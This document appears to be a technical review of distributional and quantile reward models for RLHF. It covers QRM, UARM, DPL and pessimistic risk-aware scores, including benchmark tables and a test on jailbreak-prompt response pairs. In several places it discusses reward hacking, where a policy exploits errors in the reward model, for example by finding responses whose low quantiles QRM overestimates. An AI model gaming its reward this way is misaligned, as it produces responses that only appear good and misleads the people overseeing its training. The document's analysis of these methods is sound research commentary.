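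By 2026, QRM was well behind the leading published results on RewardBench 2. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 84.1, 13.4 points above the QRM version of the same size. The Skywork model returns a single score, so better training evidently improved accuracy far more than predicting a distribution did. A language model that judges responses against explicit criteria can score slightly higher. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports 85.8 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge.

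### What the training labels contain

QRM's spread can measure disagreement among people only if its training labels contain that disagreement. The labels for at least 11 of the 19 attributes come from AI raters. The title of the UltraFeedback paper refers to "scaled AI feedback", the title of the CodeUltraFeedback paper to "an LLM-as-a-judge dataset", and the OpenOrca attribute is a judge model's score. People rated HelpSteer's five attributes and BeaverTails' safety attribute. Any variation in an AI judge's scores among similar responses comes from the judge's inconsistency or from real differences between the responses, so it doesn't show how many people would object.

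Nor do the regressions get several ratings of the same response. Dorka lists training on raw, conflicting annotations as future work.

A dataset with one human rating per response can still reveal disagreement if it has enough similar responses. Suppose it has a thousand near-identical responses, each rated by a different person, and 40% of people would give 0.2 while 60% would give 0.9. About 400 labels would be 0.2 and 600 would be 0.9, so quantile regression would identify both groups even though no response was rated twice. This is the best case for QRM, and it requires each label to be one person's rating.

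Averaging labels destroys most of this information. If three people from the same population rate each response and the dataset stores their mean, the labels are 0.2, 0.43, 0.67 or 0.9, with probabilities of 6%, 29%, 43% and 22%. Most labels then lie between the two camps' ratings, at values that nobody gave. Quantile regression would learn a single hump with its peak at 0.67.

This problem probably affects QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which Dorka trained on the five attributes of HelpSteer2. Several people rated each response in that dataset, but *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original public release contains only aggregated ratings and excludes samples with high disagreement. If Dorka used that release, the training data lacked the most divisive responses and contained only averaged ratings for the rest.

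### Spread without disagreement

Even perfect individual labels would leave a second problem. QRM sees a response only through the backbone's features $h$, and different responses can have nearly the same features. The spread of labels $l$ among responses with the same features has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[l \mid h] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[l \mid x,y] \,\big|\, h\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[l \mid x,y] \,\big|\, h\big]$$

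The first part is disagreement about one and the same response. The second is variation in average quality that the features fail to capture.

Suppose half of a set of algebra solutions contain a sign error, and the raters all agree, giving those solutions 0 and the others 1. If the features don't capture the error, the regression gets the same inputs labeled 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so it predicts the same distribution as it would if raters were evenly split on each solution. More labels wouldn't correct this, but a better backbone would. The spread is therefore aleatoric only relative to the features, and a wide distribution could mean either that raters disagree or that the features don't distinguish good responses from bad ones in that case.

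Comparing the predicted spread with repeated human ratings of the same responses would help distinguish the two. Dorka reports no such comparison.

### Models trained on individual judgments

Zhang and colleagues did make this kind of comparison for other reward models. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref, with four raters for each of 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five raters for each of 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless none had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did, or over 30% of the two combined.

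Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. In the diverging examples the researchers examined by hand, errors in a response played a role in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while different tastes in length played a role in 38% and 44%. Such differences in taste may not show up in QRM's attribute scores. Two raters can give a response the same verbosity score because they agree it is very detailed, even though only one of them likes the detail. The verbosity quantiles would then be narrow despite the disagreement.

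The main test was whether a reward model could tell pairs of responses on which raters substantially disagreed from pairs on which they largely agreed. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a random pair from the first group as more divisive than a random pair from the second, so 0.5 is chance. For models that give each response a single score, the researchers treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement.

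| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score models | 0.400–0.494 | 0.481–0.489 | 0.638–0.663 | 0.669–0.683 |
| Mean and variance, DPL's training loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| Mean and variance, new training loss | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
| Probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – | 0.659 |

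None of the single-score models beat chance. Their predicted gaps were about as large for divisive pairs as for pairs on which everyone agreed, and training on every individual judgment instead of the majority vote didn't help. Skywork's cleaned 27-billion-parameter model, the single-score model used as the backbone of QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scored 0.494 on MultiPref.

DPL is trained only on which response won. Zhang and colleagues' version predicts how many raters will call a pair a tie, a slight preference or a strong one, and it allows for raters giving similar scores to similar responses. It detected disagreement better than DPL and was as accurate as the single-score models. The best detector on HelpSteer2 predicts the share of raters who will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and measures divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5.

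An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest, since the model would rank about one in three such comparisons incorrectly. But the predictions were good enough to be useful. Zhang and colleagues used them to rank the prompts of WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers, and read the 50 that seemed most divisive. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and in eight the task was underspecified.

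The study did not include QRM. The most similar model it tested predicts ratings from 1 to 5, and it also learns a distribution of absolute scores. But that model had every rater's score for each response, while QRM had one number, often from an AI, and a frozen backbone. It would be surprising if QRM's spread scored above 0.648 at detecting disagreement, and it could well score lower.

### Calibrating the quantiles

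*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) again uses quantile regression, with the same backbone as the original QRM. Its method, UARM, replaces the separate linear regressions with a small neural network that learns all the quantiles together, and it uses the median as the reward. It also adds a calibration step, because the range between quantiles fitted to the training data may be too narrow for new responses.

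UARM is calibrated on a held-out 20% of the training data. The quantiles divide the reward scale into $K$ intervals that should each contain an equal share of labels. For each held-out response, UARM finds the smallest $m$ for which the narrowest run of $m$ neighboring intervals contains the actual label. It then picks the value of $m$ large enough for 90% of the held-out labels and gives each new response its own narrowest run of that length.

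With 20 intervals, a prediction interval would need a run of about 18 if the quantiles were accurate. If the calibration data show that 19 are needed, the model was overconfident, and all its prediction intervals become wider. Their widths still differ between responses because the quantiles are further apart for some than for others.

This procedure should cover 90% of labels on average if new responses resemble the held-out ones. Showing that coverage also holds for individual responses requires further assumptions, including that the reward distribution has a single peak. The responses QRM was meant to represent, those that split raters into two camps, violate that assumption.

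Pan and colleagues test UARM by ranking responses by interval width, keeping the half with the narrowest intervals, and measuring how much of the variation in those responses' labels the model explains. This measure is called R²@50, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Random half | Best baseline | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
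| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM's interval widths thus help identify which predictions to trust, although the lead over the best baseline is small on the first two datasets. Quantiles alone don't explain the results, because conformalized quantile regression, an older way of calibrating quantile predictions, reached only 0.409, 0.623 and 0.881. The baselines did not include QRM. The results also omit the share of labels that fell inside the intervals, which would have tested calibration directly.

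R²@50 measures how predictable a label is, and labels can be hard to predict for any of the reasons above. Pan and colleagues interpret a wide interval as uncertainty in the reward model, whereas Dorka interprets a wide distribution as disagreement among people. Both models learn from the same kind of labels with the same loss, and neither paper checks its interpretation against several people's ratings of the same response.

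UARM is meant to reduce the influence of responses with wide intervals during reinforcement learning. The abstract states that this reduces reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model, and improves alignment compared with standard training. The paper reports no policy-training results to support this, because all its experiments test reward models on fixed datasets. Pan and colleagues leave broader evaluation of RLHF performance to future work.

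## Training a language model to avoid poorly rated responses

Dorka also used QRM's distribution to train a language model to avoid responses that some users would find very bad, even if others would like them. The mean of the distribution can't capture that aim, so Dorka replaced it with a risk-aware score.

### A score that penalizes low ratings

If $r$ is a reward drawn from the distribution QRM predicts for a response, the risk-aware score is

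$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[-e^{-\lambda r}\right]$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how heavily low rewards count. The function $-e^{-\lambda r}$ climbs steeply when $r$ is low and flattens out when $r$ is high, so a very low rating costs more than an equally extreme high rating gains. Dorka approximates the expectation by applying the function to each of the 19 final quantiles and averaging the results:

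$$U \approx -\frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{-\lambda Q_{mix}(\tau_k)}$$

With $\lambda = 5$, a response that everyone rates 0.5 scores −0.082. A response that half of raters give 0.1 and the other half 0.9 has the same mean, but it scores −0.309. A response that everyone rated about 0.235 would get that same score, so training treats the divisive response as a fairly bad one. (The 19 quantiles would give −0.324, because ten of them are 0.1 and only nine are 0.9.)

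Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 20 lowers the divisive response's equivalent rating from 0.42 to 0.13. The equivalent rating approaches the mean as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and it approaches the lowest rating anyone gave as $\lambda$ grows.

QRM's lowest quantile is 0.05, so the score can miss low ratings from fewer than 5% of raters. If 4% of raters give a response 0 and the rest give it 0.9, all 19 quantiles are 0.9 and the response scores 0.9. The exact formula would give it 0.60.

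The larger problem is that QRM averages quantiles across attributes before it applies the exponential, so it doesn't penalize conflict between attributes. For example, a response certain to get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, weighted equally, scores −0.082, the same as if everyone had rated it 0.5. If QRM applied the exponential to each attribute's quantiles first and then averaged the results with the gating weights, the response would score −0.309. QRM already computes the quantiles and weights needed for this.

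Averaging also weakens the penalty for disagreement about a single attribute. If raters split between 0.1 and 0.9 on safety but all give 0.5 for helpfulness, about half of the final quantiles are 0.3 and half are 0.7. The response then counts as 0.41, which is 0.09 below the mean instead of 0.265.

### Two policies, one reward model

Dorka fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies. Dorka then trained two copies of the fine-tuned model, usually called policies at this stage, with reinforcement learning on prompts from the same dataset, with replies of up to 512 tokens. The risk-neutral policy received the mean of QRM's distribution as its reward, and the risk-aware policy received QRM's risk-aware score.

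The training algorithm was REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend as a simpler alternative to PPO, the standard choice at the time. PPO treats every token as a separate decision and trains a second network to predict future reward. RLOO treats the whole response as one decision and needs no such network. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. Dorka used two samples per prompt, in which case the update is

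$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

with the KL penalty included in the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

If two responses receive rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, the update makes the first more probable and the second less probable, in proportion to the 0.3 gap. If the rewards are equal, nothing changes. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO consistently beat PPO in their tests.

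By the end of training, the risk-aware policy had higher predicted quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25, and the two policies had similar predicted means. Dorka plots these results but doesn't state the size of the gap in the text. The paper gives no value for $\lambda$ or the KL coefficient and mentions no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how risk-averse the policy was or whether a second run would produce the same gap.

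The similar means also imply that the risk-aware policy, as scored by QRM, gives up some of the highest ratings to avoid some of the lowest. QRM's mean is the average of its 19 quantiles, so if the lowest five rise and the mean stays the same, the other 14 must fall in total. If each of the lowest five rose by 0.03, the other 14 would have to fall by about 0.011 on average.

### Did the policy write fewer bad responses?

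Dorka concludes in the abstract that the risk-aware policy generates "fewer extremely negative responses". The only evidence for this is scores from QRM, which also provided the rewards for training both policies. No person or independent model evaluated the responses.

The experiment shows that the risk-aware score is usable for training. Reinforcement learning raised the low end of QRM's distribution without lowering the predicted mean. But the risk-aware score goes up whenever the low quantiles go up, so training on it was likely to raise them. A policy can also raise them by finding responses whose low quantiles QRM overestimates. This would be a form of reward hacking, and it would look the same as real improvement in QRM's grades.

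The curves track the low end of the predicted ratings for a response, presumably averaged over many responses, so even if every predicted quantile were accurate, they would not measure how many bad responses the policy writes. If five of 100 responses are terrible and have a 0.05 quantile of 0, and the other 95 have a 0.05 quantile of 0.40, the average is 0.38. Raising the 95 to 0.45 would raise the average to 0.43 without reducing the number of terrible responses. Counting the responses below some threshold would test the claim directly.

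Risk aversion doesn't require a distribution for each response, because one can apply $-e^{-\lambda r}$ to an ordinary reward model's single score. With $\lambda = 5$, a policy whose responses all get 0.5 would average −0.082, and a policy that alternates between responses worth 0.1 and 0.9 would average −0.309. Training on this function of QRM's mean would therefore discourage occasional bad responses too. Dorka doesn't report a third policy trained this way, and without that comparison we can't tell what the other information in the 19 quantiles adds.

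In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues did use outside tests for their trained policies. They started each policy from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and trained it on UltraFeedback prompts, changing only the reward model. The policy trained with their distributional model scored 2.0 on Arena-Hard v2 and 74.8 on MT-Bench, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. The policy trained with FsfairX, the single-score model that QRM uses as its backbone, scored 1.3 and 73.6. The policy trained with ArmoRM also scored lower than the distributional model's policy on both benchmarks. This is some evidence that training with a distributional reward model can produce a better policy, though the gains are small and both Arena-Hard scores are near the bottom of the scale. The benchmarks also measure general quality rather than how often a policy writes an awful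 response.

### An earlier test with outside labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already used DPL in 2023 to judge responses by the low end of their reward distributions, and this approach did well in a test with independent labels.

DPL tries to capture the variation caused by "hidden context", which is anything that influences a rater but isn't given to the reward model, such as income, the labeling instructions or a momentary lapse of attention.

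It may seem odd that choices between responses can reveal this variation, since no rater ever gives a number. The information lies in how a response fares against different opponents. A response worth 0.5 to everyone always beats one worth 0.3 and always loses to one worth 0.7. A response worth 0.1 to half of raters and 0.9 to the other half wins half the time against both. In the version of DPL that performed best, the model assigns probabilities $\hat p$ to ten evenly spaced values $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ between 0 and 1, and the predicted chance that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

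$$\sum_{i > j} \hat p(u_i \mid a)\,\hat p(u_j \mid b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \hat p(u_i \mid a)\,\hat p(u_i \mid b)$$

Comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank responses by their average value, though. For example, one response might be worth 3 to half of raters and −1 to the rest, and another might be worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Their average values are 1 and −1, but each beats a response worth 0 exactly half the time. The paper proves that no method can always recover this ranking from choices alone.

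For the main test, the researchers trained reward models based on LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF, where some choices reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. The criterion was usually clear from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behavior. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the other criterion. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response, as labeled in an earlier study by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. For ordinary prompts, helpfulness accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response that people judged more helpful.

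| Reward model | Ranks responses by | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, mean and variance | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten values | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
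| DPL, ten values | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the 0.01 quantile cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% (25 pairs), compared with 25.1% (47 pairs) for the standard model trained on the same data. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean-and-variance version improved on the standard model by only nine pairs. The gain came from using the low quantile rather than from DPL training itself, since both DPL models did worse than the standard model when they ranked responses by the mean. Helpfulness accuracy fell by about two points.

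Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how reward models ranked responses but did not train a policy. They expect that a reward model with a lower jailbreak rate would produce a chatbot that is harder to jailbreak, but a policy in training can find responses unlike those in the 187 pairs. The hidden context was also unusually stark because the team created much of it by relabeling. Zhang and colleagues later found that a model trained with DPL's loss did only a little better than chance on real disagreement between raters.

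The result doesn't carry over easily to QRM either. The 0.01 quantile worked because harmful responses were attractive for helpfulness but unacceptable for safety, and DPL had learned both criteria from the same pool of choices. QRM loses information about this conflict when it averages quantiles across attributes. It can still rank a jailbroken response low, but this depends mainly on the gating network giving safety enough weight for that prompt.

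### The same score with a logarithm

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a closely related score from a worst-case argument. They imagine an adversary who replaces the predicted reward distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, but must pay for moving away from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \inf_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

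For the response that half of raters give 0.1 and half give 0.9, with $\beta = 0.2$, the adversary's best choice is to raise the probability of 0.1 from 50% to 98%. This lowers the expected reward to 0.114 and adds a penalty of 0.121, for a total of 0.235. The total matches the earlier equivalent rating because $\beta = 0.2$ corresponds to $\lambda = 5$. It approaches the mean reward as $\beta$ grows, because changes are penalized more heavily, and the worst possible reward as $\beta$ approaches zero.

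For a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$, a rule researchers already used with ensembles of reward models. This rule is a poor approximation when raters split into two groups. In the example, it gives 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives −0.3, lower than any rating the response received, while the exact formula gives 0.17.

When $\lambda = 1/\beta$, this score and Dorka's are increasing functions of each other, so they always rank single responses in the same order. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same equivalence. The method generates several candidate responses and returns the one with the highest pessimistic reward, without training a policy. On prompts with high disagreement, human scores had a higher mean and a smaller spread for the chosen responses than for the baseline responses. *DARC* usually estimates disagreement from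 how a reward model's scores vary under perturbation, so this is evidence for the scoring rule and not for QRM's quantiles.

The logarithm does matter in reinforcement learning, because training averages the score over many responses. Dorka's score, which omits the logarithm, averages −0.082 for a policy whose responses all get 0.5 and −0.309 for one that alternates between responses everyone rates 0.1 and responses everyone rates 0.9. With the logarithm, a response that everyone rates the same scores exactly that rating, so both policies average 0.5. Both scores penalize disagreement about a response, but Dorka's also penalizes inconsistency from one response to the next, so it seems better suited to avoiding occasional terrible answers.

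The drawback of Dorka's score is that the same KL coefficient restrains the policy weakly when responses are bad and very strongly when they are good. With $\lambda = 5$, the score rises by 0.239 when a unanimous rating goes from 0.1 to 0.2, but by only 0.007 when the rating goes from 0.8 to 0.9. The logarithmic score rises by 0.1 whenever every rating of a response rises by 0.1. If Dorka used one coefficient for both policies, they differed in how tightly the penalty held them to the reference model as well as in risk aversion.

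For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the KL coefficient from policy training as the $\beta$ in their score, but they note that the two play different roles and need not be equal. They also show that a Bayesian derivation leads instead to $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, under which uncertainty raises the reward and the divisive response would count as a 0.765. They prefer the pessimistic version as a defense against reward hacking, and for that purpose the spread has to measure uncertainty about the reward model's predictions. QRM's spread is supposed to measure something else, so using it in their formula would discourage a policy from giving divisive responses without necessarily protecting it from the reward model's mistakes. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test any of this.

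It also describes QRM slightly inaccurately, as optimizing the lower quantiles of the distribution. Dorka's formula uses all 19 quantiles. In the running example, the 0.05 quantile is 0.1 both for the divisive response and for one that everyone rates 0.1, so optimizing that quantile would treat them as equally bad. Dorka's score is −0.309 for the first and −0.607 for the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues, not Dorka, ranked responses by a single low quantile.

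### Quantiles of other distributions

Two methods from 2025 have names similar to QRM's but use different quantiles. QRM's quantiles describe the possible scores of one response. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which uses quantiles of the scores across a policy's responses. If a policy writes 1,000 responses and a reward model gives each a single score, the 0.05 quantile is the score that the worst 50 fall below. Users choose which quantiles to improve and by how much, for one kind of reward or several, and the method adds terms to the reward to enforce those targets.

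In experiments on conversation and code generation, the method significantly improved quality in the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance. It is a more direct way to pursue Dorka's stated goal of fewer very bad responses, and it works with ordinary single-score rewards. However, it cannot distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that divides people, which QRM was built to do.

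In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, by Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), the reward itself is a rank. The method samples responses to a prompt from the reference model and gives a new response the fraction of them that score no higher:

$$\mathcal{R}_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x)}\left\{\mathcal{R}(x,y') \leq \mathcal{R}(x,y)\right\}$$

A response that scores at least as high as 17 of 20 reference responses gets 0.85, whether or not raters would agree about it. Matrenok and colleagues use these ranks because they simplify the math. The best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula, but it contains a normalizing constant that is normally impractical to compute. When scores are continuous, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the constant exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. The method can then train on individual scored responses, whereas related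 methods need pairs.

The method could take its underlying scores from QRM. Dorka's score and the logarithmic one would then produce identical rewards, because the method uses only the ranking of responses to the same prompt.
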